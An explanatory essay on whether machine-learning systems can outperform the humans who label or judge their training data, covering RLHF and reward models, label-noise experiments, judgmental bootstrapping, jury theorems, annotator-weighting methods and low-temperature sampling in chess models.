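# Can a trained machine become more reliable than its human trainers, and what does their disagreement leave it to learn?

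## What does it mean for a machine to be more reliable than its trainers?

Many machine-learning systems learn from people how to respond. Ophthalmologists grade photographs of the retina, and a network fitted to those grades then grades new photographs. Contract workers pick the better of two chatbot answers, and a company adjusts its chatbot to write more answers like the ones they picked. The people a system learns from are its trainers, and a trainer who judges the system's outputs is an evaluator. Trainers make mistakes and contradict each other, which raises the questions of whether a system that learns from them can become better than they are, and what it learns where they disagree. Much of the confusion about this comes from the phrase "better than its trainers", which has several meanings.

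### Labels, demonstrations and comparisons

A trained system of this sort is a mathematical function. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a question or a chess position, and returns a probability for every possible output. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them little by little so that the outputs fit some body of human material more closely. The target is the set of answers that developers want training to produce, and it can differ from the material. For example, a hospital wants to know the true state of a patient's retina but has only what some doctors wrote down.

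Human trainers provide three kinds of training material. A label is an answer that a person picks from a fixed list, such as a grade from one to five for the severity of an eye disease. A demonstration is a whole response that a person produces for the system to imitate, such as a written reply or a move in a game. A comparison is a person's judgment that one output is better than another. People can often compare outputs that they could not produce themselves. For example, many readers can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

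Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique best known from ChatGPT, uses both demonstrations and comparisons. OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard three-step recipe, with about 40 contractors as trainers.

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model, GPT-3, to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
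2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score.
3. The language model answered some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model's parameters towards answers with high scores. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the model of step 1. No human labels enter at this stage.

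Ouyang and colleagues caution that the resulting model is fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values at large. RLHF is also only one of the methods developers now use on a language model after its initial training on text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside imitation of good answers and a newer method that rewards answers a developer can verify as correct, without using human preferences as a substitute for correctness.

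The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

which is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score has no meaning by itself. Training looks for scores that make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. A reward model that had put the chosen answer 2 points ahead incurs a loss of 0.13, and one that had put it 2 points behind incurs 2.13.

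The formula can also be used to infer the lead from the evaluators' choices. If they choose A three times in four, the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. That split could arise because every evaluator wavers and picks A three times in four, or because three quarters of the evaluators always pick A and the rest always pick B. The reward model learns the same lead in both cases, but only in the first is there noise to average out.

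### Reliability and accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which a judge gives the same answer to the same case on different occasions, while accuracy is the degree to which the answers match the truth, where there is one. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too heavy every morning is reliable but inaccurate. An old scale whose readings vary by a kilo or so to either side of the true weight is unreliable, though its average over a month would be about right.

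If reliability means only consistency, a machine can easily be more reliable than its trainers. A network with fixed parameters and no random sampling always returns the same output for the same input, whereas the eye doctors in *Who Said What* (2017), by Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, agreed with their own earlier grade only 70.7% of the time. Chatbots usually do sample at random, so they don't automatically have this advantage. A machine can also be consistent without being accurate, as a program that grades every retina as healthy would be. People who ask whether a machine can be more reliable than its trainers mostly want to know whether it will be right more often.

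It matters why trainers give the answers they do. Random errors, as when a tired grader clicks the wrong box, vary without pattern from case to case or person to person, so in large numbers they tend to cancel out. Shared error pushes most trainers in the same direction. If a generation of doctors learned the same outdated rule, collecting more labels from them only repeats it. There is no reason to think shared error is rare, and *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that non-experts often hold the same misconceptions about a topic. Sometimes trainers also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. One evaluator may prefer a blunt answer to a question about a failing marriage and another a gentle one, and no fact would settle the matter.

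Judgements of value bring further complications, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues describe in *Position* (2026). Some evaluators have no opinion and pick an answer because the task requires one. Others have firm opinions but interpret the question differently, so one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking the same person again can expose a missing opinion, because the answer tends to change. It does not expose differing interpretations, because each evaluator repeats the earlier verdict, and it does not expose errors that evaluators share. High reliability therefore rules out a good deal of noise, but the trainers may still be wrong or answering different questions.

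### Three ways to beat the trainers

Suppose five graders each sort ten retina photographs into five grades of disease, and each photograph has a true grade that a later examination establishes. Two systems, P and Q, which learned from these graders' earlier work, sort the same photographs. The table uses invented numbers and marks each wrong grade with an x. On photograph 10, four graders and both systems chose the same wrong grade.

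| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | | | x | | | | x | | | x | 7 |
| Grader B | | x | | | x | | | | x | x | 6 |
| Grader C | | x | | x | | x | | x | | | 6 |
| Grader D | x | | x | | x | | | x | | x | 5 |
| Grader E | x | | | x | | x | x | | | x | 5 |
| Majority vote | | | | | | | | | | x | 9 |
| System P | | x | | x | | | x | | | x | 6 |
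| System Q | | | | | x | | | | | x | 8 |

The average grader gets 5.8 photographs right, the best grader gets 7, and a majority vote among the five gets 9. Systems P and Q could both be called "better than the experts". System P beats the average grader but does worse than the best one. System Q beats every individual grader but does worse than the majority vote, which requires no trained machine.

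Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, chose the best trainer as their standard. They write $R(f)$ for the average reward that a judge $f$ earns on a set of test cases (here, the share of correct grades), and they speak of transcendence when the learned function $\hat f$ satisfies

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

where the $f_i$ are the experts who produced the training data. With the mean in place of the maximum, the condition becomes beating the average trainer. With the reward of the majority answer on the right-hand side, it becomes beating the pooled answer.

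These conditions have no fixed order of difficulty. Suppose instead that four graders agree on a wrong grade for photographs 7 to 10 and are right about the others, while the fifth errs only on photograph 1. The majority vote now gets 6 right, fewer than the average grader (6.6) and far fewer than the fifth grader (9). Pooling helps when graders make different mistakes, but it does harm when most of them share a mistake and outvote the one who is right. In this example, a system that got 7 right would beat the pooled answer and lose to the best trainer.

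Published evaluations define the human baseline in different ways, often using people who had no part in training the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. This baseline can be higher than any one expert's overall score, because the best attempt can come from a different expert each time. In the table, every photograph has at least one grader who got it right, so the equivalent baseline would be a perfect 10, though no grader scored above 7.

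Often nobody knows the truth, so researchers use the human majority vote as the answer key. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that a system can then match the humans but never appear better than them. By this key, the majority vote in the table scores ten out of ten by construction. System Q scores nine, because it departs from the majority on photograph 5. A flawless system would also score nine, because the majority is wrong on photograph 10.

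Calderon and colleagues instead propose setting aside one human annotator at a time and checking whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the absent person does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. A model that passes against at least half of the annotators may replace them. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people labelled different items. It replaces one randomly drawn human label per item with the model's label and tests whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. Of 201 pairings of a language model with a dataset, 71 passed with the default prompt and 95 passed with the best prompt for each model. Both tests compare the model with ordinary annotators, though, and measure agreement with other people, so on a case like photograph 10 a model would score better by making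 the common mistake.

### Are the labels an upper bound?

It seems that a pupil who learns only from a teacher's answers cannot end up knowing more than the teacher. Similarly, Guan and colleagues write that, intuitively, the quality of the training labels should be an upper bound on the performance of the trained network. This intuition is reasonable because training penalises departures from the labels, so wherever a label is wrong, a system that gives the right answer fits the data worse than one that repeats the mistake.

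The intuition is provably correct for exact copying. A system that reproduces the five graders' answers in the proportions they gave them is in effect picking one grader at random for each photograph and repeating that person's grade. Its expected score is the average of the graders' scores, 5.8, which cannot exceed the best grader's score. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for a learner that matches the mixture of its experts perfectly, assuming that each expert is equally likely to have labelled any given input.

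Yet the majority vote in the table uses only the same fifty labels, of which 29 (58%) are correct, and it still gets nine of the ten photographs right. The bound therefore depends on how much the labels together reveal about the right answer, not on the quality of a typical label. Together they can reveal far more than any one of them does. Guan and colleagues themselves reject the intuition when the errors are random, citing a network that made far fewer mistakes than its labels contained.

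All of these calculations required true grades for comparison. When five evaluators split three to two over the blunt answer and the gentle one, no later examination will show that two of them were wrong, so "more accurate than its trainers" has no clear meaning until someone defines the target. Omar and colleagues note that in most projects researchers want one target per item and care only about the signal that annotators share, while in others they want to capture the disagreement itself. This leaves the questions of when the intuition that trainers set an upper bound is wrong, and what the bound is when the trainers disagree.

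## Can a machine make fewer mistakes than the one person who taught it?

In the table of ten retina photographs, the majority vote beat every grader because five people had graded each photograph. A single trainer usually gives one label per photograph, so there is no majority to take. A learner can still cancel out much of that person's random error because it fits one rule to many similar photographs, and the correct labels on most of them outweigh a mistake on one.

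### How random errors cancel

Suppose a doctor sorts photographs into "diseased" and "healthy". Take a group of photographs that look alike to the learner, and let $p$ be the share of them that truly show disease. The doctor knows the right answer every time but writes down the opposite with probability $e$, and these slips have nothing to do with what the photograph shows. A photograph gets the label "diseased" either because it shows disease and the doctor did not slip, or because it shows none and the doctor did. The probability of that label is therefore

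$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Under the logarithmic loss described earlier for reward models, a learner does best when its predicted probabilities match these frequencies. If $e$ is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.9, it gives "diseased" a probability of 0.66. It is less confident than it would be with correct labels, but it still picks "diseased" if it must choose one answer. If $p$ is 0.2, the formula gives 0.38 and the learner picks "healthy", which is again the better choice. The formula gives 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ whatever $e$ is, and when $e$ is below one half it rises with $p$ because the factor $1-2e$ is positive. The noisy probability is therefore above one half exactly when $p$ is, so with enough examples the learner makes the same choices as it would if the doctor made no mistakes.

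At $e = 0.5$, the labels are random, so the learner can learn nothing from them. Above 0.5, the factor is negative, and the learner always picks the less likely answer.

The result fails more easily when the doctor makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. Say the doctor misses 40% of the diseased photographs and raises a false alarm on 10% of the healthy ones. The probability of the label "diseased" is then $0.5p + 0.1$, which reaches one half only at $p = 0.8$, so the learner would answer "healthy" for a group of photographs of which 70% show disease. The labels still contain enough information for a developer who knew both error rates to correct this by lowering the learner's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), the two error rates must in general add up to less than one for every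 input for labels to stay informative in this way.

With ten classes, a teacher can be wrong most of the time and still give the right label more often than any other. Suppose someone labels images of handwritten digits and gets 80% of them wrong, choosing among the nine wrong digits at random. Out of 1,000 images of a seven, about 200 get the label "seven" and about 89 get each of the other digits. The right label would remain the most common until the error rate reached 90%, at which point the teacher is guessing.

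### A teacher who is wrong four times in five

In 2017 Guan and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known true labels. They changed a share of the correct labels to random wrong ones and trained a small neural network on 50,000 of the images. They made the changes once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by training on the same image with different labels. Then they tested it on 10,000 new images.

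| Wrong labels in training | Network's errors on new images |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

When its teacher was wrong 80% of the time, the network was wrong about 8% of the time. When the researchers made the labels even less accurate, the network eventually stopped finding the pattern and its error rate rose sharply.

These mistakes came from a computer choosing at random, not from a person, which is why the network's behaviour follows the derivation so closely. Guan and colleagues calculated the mutual information between a label and the truth, which is how much the label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. It is 2.3 nats (a unit of information) for a correct label and 0.044 for a label that is right only 20% of the time. The 60,000 noisy labels should therefore carry as much information as about 1,148 correct ones, and in practice the network did about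 as well with 1,000 correct labels. So a trainer's random errors waste a great deal of labelling effort, but more labelling can make up for them.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, took the same idea further by adding random labels to a fixed stock of correct ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a digit gets its true label only about one percentage point more often than chance. Their best network still classified over 90% of new digits correctly. It needed more data as the noise grew, with 90% accuracy requiring about 2,000 correct labels at ten random labels per correct one and about 10,000 at fifty.

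Rolnick and colleagues also made some wrong labels much more common than others, and accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. In all these tests, though, the chance of a wrong label depended only on which digit the image showed, so a neatly written seven was as likely to be mislabeled as a scrawled one.

Real labellers find some images harder than others. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. About 18% of individual labels were wrong, and the mistakes depended on the particular image as well as its class. The researchers found human errors harder to learn from than artificial ones. On a version with 100 classes, about 40% of the labels were wrong. For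 pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong, so collecting more labels from the same workers would not correct the error.

Researchers now try to imitate such errors in their tests, with mixed success. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) points out that a common method assigns mistakes along randomly chosen directions in the data, so they may look nothing like a medical expert's. The digit experiments therefore prove that a machine can make fewer mistakes than a bad teacher, but they are a poor guide to how many fewer it will make than a human one.

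### Goldberg's psychologists

Psychologists had found a similar effect decades earlier, with human judges and a much simpler learner. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) considered judges such as a psychologist at a suicide-prevention centre, who rates how much danger each caller is in and seldom learns what became of them. Boredom, fatigue and illness make such a person judge identical cases differently on different days. Goldberg asked how to remove this inconsistency and keep the expertise, and whether this was possible without knowing the true outcomes.

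To test the idea, he needed a task with known outcomes. He used data that another psychologist, Paul Meehl, had collected on 861 psychiatric patients at seven hospitals and clinics, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

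Goldberg then used linear regression to build a model of each psychologist. The regression finds 11 weights, one per score, that bring the weighted sum of a patient's scores as close as possible to the psychologist's rating. The weighted sum then replaces that rating. He fitted the models without the diagnoses, which he used only to compare each model with its psychologist. He compared them on validity, the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses, which is 0 for worthless ratings and 1 for perfect ones. He also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists to create a "composite judge", and built a model of that.

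| | Validity of the ratings | Validity of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | .39 | .43 |
| Composite judge | .35 | .33 |
| Typical judge (mean of 29) | .28 | .31 |
| Least accurate | .14 | .16 |

The models of 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%) were more accurate than the psychologists themselves. This advantage did not depend on the models having already seen the test patients. When Goldberg fitted each model to half of the patients and compared it with the psychologist on the other half, 86% of the models were still more accurate. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, 72% were. The psychologists did noticeably better in only one of the seven groups of patients, a group of 181 in which the typical psychologist scored .20 and the typical model .13.

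The gain is real but small, and it meets only the easiest of the earlier standards for beating one's trainers. The typical model was better than the typical psychologist, but worse than the best psychologist and worse than the average of all the psychologists' ratings. A linear formula fitted directly to the diagnoses would have reached .46.

### Where the advantage comes from

Goldberg's equation for the model's advantage starts from an existing result about human judgment, the lens model equation, which splits a judge's validity $r_a$ into a part that a weighted sum can capture and a part that it cannot:

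$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The values below are for the typical judge over all 861 patients.

- $R_e$ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear prediction of them from the 11 scores. It depends on the patients and the questionnaire, not on the judge, and no weighted sum of the scores can do better. Its value is .46.
- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the judge's model and those of the best linear formula. It measures how good the judge's weights are. Its value is .68.
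- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own model, so it measures how closely the judge sticks to a fixed set of weights. Its value is .77.
- $C$ is the correlation between two sets of leftovers: whatever the best linear formula misses about the diagnoses, and whatever the judge's model misses about the judge's ratings. If it is positive, the judge has noticed something true that a weighted sum cannot express. Its value is .08.

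The model follows its own weights perfectly, so its validity is just $G R_e$, which is .68 × .46 or .31. Subtracting the judge's validity gives the model's advantage:

$$\Delta = G R_e (1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The first term is the validity the judge loses by departing from the weights, and the second is the validity the judge gains by departing in the right direction. For the typical judge, the first term is .31 × .23, or .072, and the second is .08 × .89 × .64, or .046, so the difference is .026. Goldberg reports .028 because he averaged the 29 separate advantages and these inputs are rounded.

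The typical psychologist's departures from the weights therefore contained some useful information, but they made the judgments less accurate overall. With the other values unchanged, $C$ would have had to rise from .08 to about .13 for the psychologist to match the model.

Replacing the composite judge with its model, by contrast, lowered the validity from .35 to .33. One psychologist's lapse on a particular profile is unlikely to coincide with the lapses of the other 28, so averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. $R_s$ rose from .77 to .89, and the first term fell to about .036. The composite's remaining departures from a weighted sum more often reflected something that many of the psychologists had seen in the profile, so $C$ rose to .13, which made the second term about .052. A linear model also removes random error, but little is left after averaging many judges, so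 the model mostly removes insight.

### How general is the gain?

The method became known as judgmental bootstrapping because it seems to let judges pull themselves up by their own bootstraps. It is unrelated to the statistical technique called bootstrapping. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the equation with data from many studies and concluded that bootstrapping would improve judgments slightly "under almost any realistic task conditions". He thought people could apply it blindly where they had no outcomes to check it against.

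Later reviews mostly support the word "slightly". *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from diagnosing patients to predicting share prices and marathon times. The model was more accurate than the person it was based on in 42 of the tasks, and its average advantage in correlation was .07, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The average advantage was .12 over novices and .03 over experts, and the interval for experts includes zero.

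On a subset of 31 studies, Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error and similar distortions. This raised the estimated advantage to .23, with experts gaining slightly more than novices. They consider this estimate more accurate, but it describes judgments and outcomes measured without error. An organisation that replaced its judges with models would probably see an advantage closer to .07. The two analyses also disagree about whether experts gain less than novices, so that remains unclear.

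The model learns less from its trainer than one might think. Goldberg's explanation was that the regression recovers the judge's underlying policy and removes the inconsistency. If so, the judge's weights should do better than arbitrary ones. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports a test of this that he and Bernard Corrigan ran on five data sets. They put all the scores on a common scale, decided in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome, and then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per data set. They also tried weighting every score equally.

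| Validity when predicting | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Value of coloured ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

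Random weights did about as well as the judges' weights in two cases and better in two. The judges' weights clearly helped only for the ellipses, where the judges had practised for 11 days with feedback. Equal weights beat the model of the judge in every case.

The reason is that weighted sums with the same signs tend to be correlated. Even $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of .80 when $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated. In Dawes's view, experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. On this account, the model beats its trainer mainly because it combines the facts the same way each time. Someone still had to choose the scores and their signs, which is much of what the trainer contributes, but the regression on the judge's verdicts was often the least useful part of the procedure.

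### What the model throws away

A model of an expert can do badly when the expert knows something that a weighted sum cannot express. Meehl's example was a broken leg. A formula that predicts races from horses' past results can still predict a win for a horse with a broken leg if it has no variable for injuries, while any spectator can see that the horse will lose. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, accepts that bootstrapping should do badly in such cases, but adds that no researcher had found the problem to be serious in practice. In his review, the model was more accurate than the expert in eight of eleven comparisons, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two.

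Experts also claim to see patterns in how facts combine. Clinicians believed that the difference between psychosis and neurosis lay in the configuration of MMPI scores, so simply adding the scores should work poorly. Goldberg's data supported them slightly, since $C$ was positive, but what they gained from seeing such patterns did not make up for their inconsistency. The ellipse study is a harder test, because its designers deliberately made an ellipse's value depend on products of its size, shape and colour. The linear models could not represent those products but were still more accurate than the people they were modelled on.

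Judges do sometimes beat their models. Kaufmann and Wittmann list a study by Grebstein in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot test results and beat their models by .14 to .19. Yet in an earlier study of the same kind of task, by Todd, the models were ahead by .05. When a model loses, it is not always clear whether the judge had insight or the model was badly built. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, and found that 77% of the officers beat their models. Goldberg noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he put them on a more suitable scale and fitted the models again to the same predictions. This time 72% of the models beat the officers. Most of the officers' apparent superiority therefore came from the way Libby had entered the ratios.

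A neural network can represent combinations that a weighted sum cannot, so it should discard less of what an expert knows, but it is also more likely to learn the expert's slips. A formula with 11 weights has little capacity to memorise 861 ratings, whereas a large network can fit them all, including the slips, unless its developers give it many more examples or otherwise constrain it.

No choice of model helps when the judge's rule is wrong. In Armstrong's review, models did clearly worse than the people they were modelled on in only one case, a study of 116 Israeli army interviewers who had rated the prospects of 26,197 conscripts. With later disciplinary offences as the measure of failure, the interviewers' ratings had a validity of .230 and their models' predictions .216. Interviewers tended to give higher ratings to conscripts who seemed independent, and Armstrong sees no reason to expect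 independent people to commit fewer offences. A person will sometimes forget to apply a bad rule, but the model applied it to every conscript.

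## What does a machine gain by learning from many people?

A second trainer may follow a better rule than the first, or at least make different mistakes. Goldberg gained more by averaging his psychologists' ratings than by modelling each psychologist separately. A machine's gain from many trainers depends on how much their mistakes differ and how the developers combine their answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

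The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785 for groups that choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. He assumed that every judge has the same probability $p$ of being right, that $p$ is above one half, and that the judges err independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties), and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

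Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for other groups gives these figures:

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75% | 98% |
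| 51% of the time | 51.5% | 53% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 25% | 2% |

The effect of adding two judges to a group of odd size shows why larger groups do better. The new judges change the verdict only if the group had split by a single vote and both of them vote against the majority. Among such close splits, right and wrong majorities occur in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$. The new judges overturn a wrong majority with probability $p^2$ and a right one with probability $(1-p)^2$. Corrections and new mistakes then occur in the ratio $(1-p)p^2$ to $p(1-p)^2$, or $p$ to $1-p$. When $p$ is 60%, the new judges correct three wrong verdicts for every two right ones they overturn. When $p$ is 40%, the ratio reverses, and each extra pair makes the group worse.

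Independence is hard to achieve, even among graders who never speak to each other. They look at the same blurred photograph and may have learned from the same textbook, so they tend to be right or wrong together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), common causes like these are abundant, and Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group is infallible is untenable. The more modest claim that larger groups do better than smaller ones is easier to defend. The theorem also requires a correct answer, so it does not apply to questions of value that have none.

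### Finding out whom to trust

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight, which wastes information if some judges are better than others. Developers usually have no answer key to identify the better ones. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that uses only the labels to estimate both the correct answers and each judge's error rates. Guan and colleagues describe it as the foundation of a large body of later work.

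Suppose five graders, J to N, have each marked ten photographs as diseased (+) or healthy (−), and nobody knows which photographs actually show disease. The labels are invented for this example.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | + |
| K | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | + |
| L | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | − | − | − |
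| M | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| N | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| Majority | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | − |

1. Guess the answers. The majority label will do as a first guess. For photograph 10 it is "healthy", by three votes to two.
2. Estimate how accurate each person is by comparing their labels with the guesses. J and K match on nine photographs out of ten, and L, M and N match on seven, so the estimates are 90% and 70%.
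3. Reweight the votes. If photograph 10 shows disease, then J and K are right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.9² × 0.3³, or 0.02187. If it shows none, the probability of these labels is 0.1² × 0.7³, or 0.00343. Assuming that both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability of disease is 0.02187 / (0.02187 + 0.00343), or 86%. The two better graders now outvote the other three.
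4. Repeat. J and K get credit for 0.86 of a correct answer on photograph 10, and the others get 0.14. After similar updates to the other nine photographs, the estimated accuracy is 98% for J and K and 61% for L, M and N. The probability that photograph 10 shows disease then rises above 99%, and further rounds change little.

Step 3 amounts to a vote in which a person with accuracy $p$ has weight $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the first round, the weights are 2.20 for J and K and 0.85 for the others, so "diseased" wins by 4.39 to 2.54. Someone who answers at random has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is informative.

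The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer. A grader who raises many false alarms but never misses a case then has little influence when calling an eye diseased and a great deal when calling one healthy. However, the method needs far more than ten photographs to justify 99% confidence. Its only evidence is agreement among the graders, so it would give J and K just as much weight if they had learned the same wrong rule.

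It also works best with several labels per case, and labels cost money. Dekel and Shamir, in *Vox Populi*, manage with one label per case by replacing the majority vote with a trained classifier. They train the classifier on all the labels, treat its predictions as provisional answers, and discard every teacher who departs from those answers too often. The classifier doesn't have to be very good. If it is wrong on a share $q$ of the cases, and a teacher makes mistakes at rate $e$ regardless of the case, the two disagree at the rate

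$$q + (1-2q)\,e$$

When the classifier's error rate $q$ is 0.2, a teacher who is wrong 10% of the time disagrees with it on 26% of cases, and a teacher who answers at random disagrees on 50%. As long as $q$ is below one half, more accurate teachers disagree with the classifier less.

Dekel and Shamir tested this on more than 8,000 pairs of a search query and a web address. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers labelled each pair as a relevant match or not. The majority label served as the answer key, while the algorithm saw only one of the fifteen labels, picked at random. At first, 35% of the labels were wrong by this key. Discarding the workers who looked worst, along with half of the data, reduced this to 27%. The benefit was smaller when each worker had contributed only about four labels.

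### A network that models each doctor

Both methods try to clean the labels, but Guan and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the grade each doctor would give. They had 126,522 retina photographs from screenings for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Fifty-four ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had graded the photographs on a five-point scale, with only a few grading each one.

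Two doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time, compared with 70.7% when one doctor graded it twice. If the doctors differed only because of momentary lapses, these figures should be about equal. The 15-point gap suggests that they also had lasting differences in how they graded, which a developer can learn about only by recording who gave each grade.

The network has a shared part, which extracts features from the photograph, and 31 outputs. Thirty outputs each predict the grades of one doctor who had graded at least 1,000 photographs, and the last predicts the grades of all the remaining doctors together. In training, each photograph affects only the outputs for the doctors who graded it, so one doctor's habit of grading too severely mostly affects that doctor's output. For a new photograph, the network averages all 31 predictions, as though the whole group had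 graded it.

In a second stage, the researchers kept these predictions fixed and learned how much weight to give each one. For each training photograph, they combined the predictions for the doctors who had not graded it, then adjusted the weights to bring the result closer to the grades the photograph had received. This gives more weight to a modelled doctor with ordinary accuracy but unusual mistakes, because that doctor's predictions help correct the others. Guan and colleagues note that estimating each doctor's reliability separately would not have this effect.

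For testing, the researchers used 3,547 other photographs. Three retina specialists had graded each one and discussed every disagreement until they agreed. The researchers left these specialists' grades out of the training data, so a network could not do well just by learning their habits.

| Network | Wrong grades on the test photographs |
|---|---|
| Trained on the doctors' average opinion | 23.83% |
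| Trained on labels cleaned by a method of the Dawid-Skene type | 23.74% |
| Models each doctor, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Models each doctor, learned weights | 20.58% |

Modelling the doctors and learning their weights removed 13.6% of the first network's errors. Cleaning the labels beforehand barely helped. Letting the weights vary from photograph to photograph didn't help either, and gave an error of 20.63%. Guan and colleagues expect larger gains if the doctors varied more in ability.

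The gain was much smaller on the photographs used for tuning, where the error fell from 9.71% to 9.35%. Doctors from the ordinary pool had graded those photographs, so the networks may have moved closer to careful expert judgment without getting much better at predicting a typical doctor's grade. But the two sets also contained different patients, and far more of those in the tuning set were healthy. The study compares the networks only with each other, so it shows a better way to learn from many doctors but doesn't show that a machine can outperform them.

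### Chess models that outplayed their data

A language model learns from a mixture of many people's writing, usually without reliable information about who was right, and it has no separate output for each person. Zhang and colleagues asked whether such a model can still do better than the best contributor.

As in the earlier example of the five graders, a model that exactly reproduces the experts' mixture earns only the average of their rewards, and more data would not change this.

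The result assumes that the model samples its output from the learned probabilities unchanged. Developers can adjust those probabilities with a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, commonly by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely output approaches one. If each expert has one answer to a question, the most likely output is the answer that most experts gave, so low-temperature sampling is a majority vote.

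Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two experts who are both usually wrong, but in different ways. In an example with invented numbers, two chess players each find the right move in some position 40% of the time. The rest of the time, the first blunders with the queen and the second with a rook. A model trained on an equal mix of their moves gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. It plays the right move 47% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 90% of the time at 0.1, and almost always near zero.

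But if both players make the same blunder, the mixture gives the right move 40% of the time and the blunder 60%. Lowering the temperature then makes the model blunder every time, so it plays worse than either of them.

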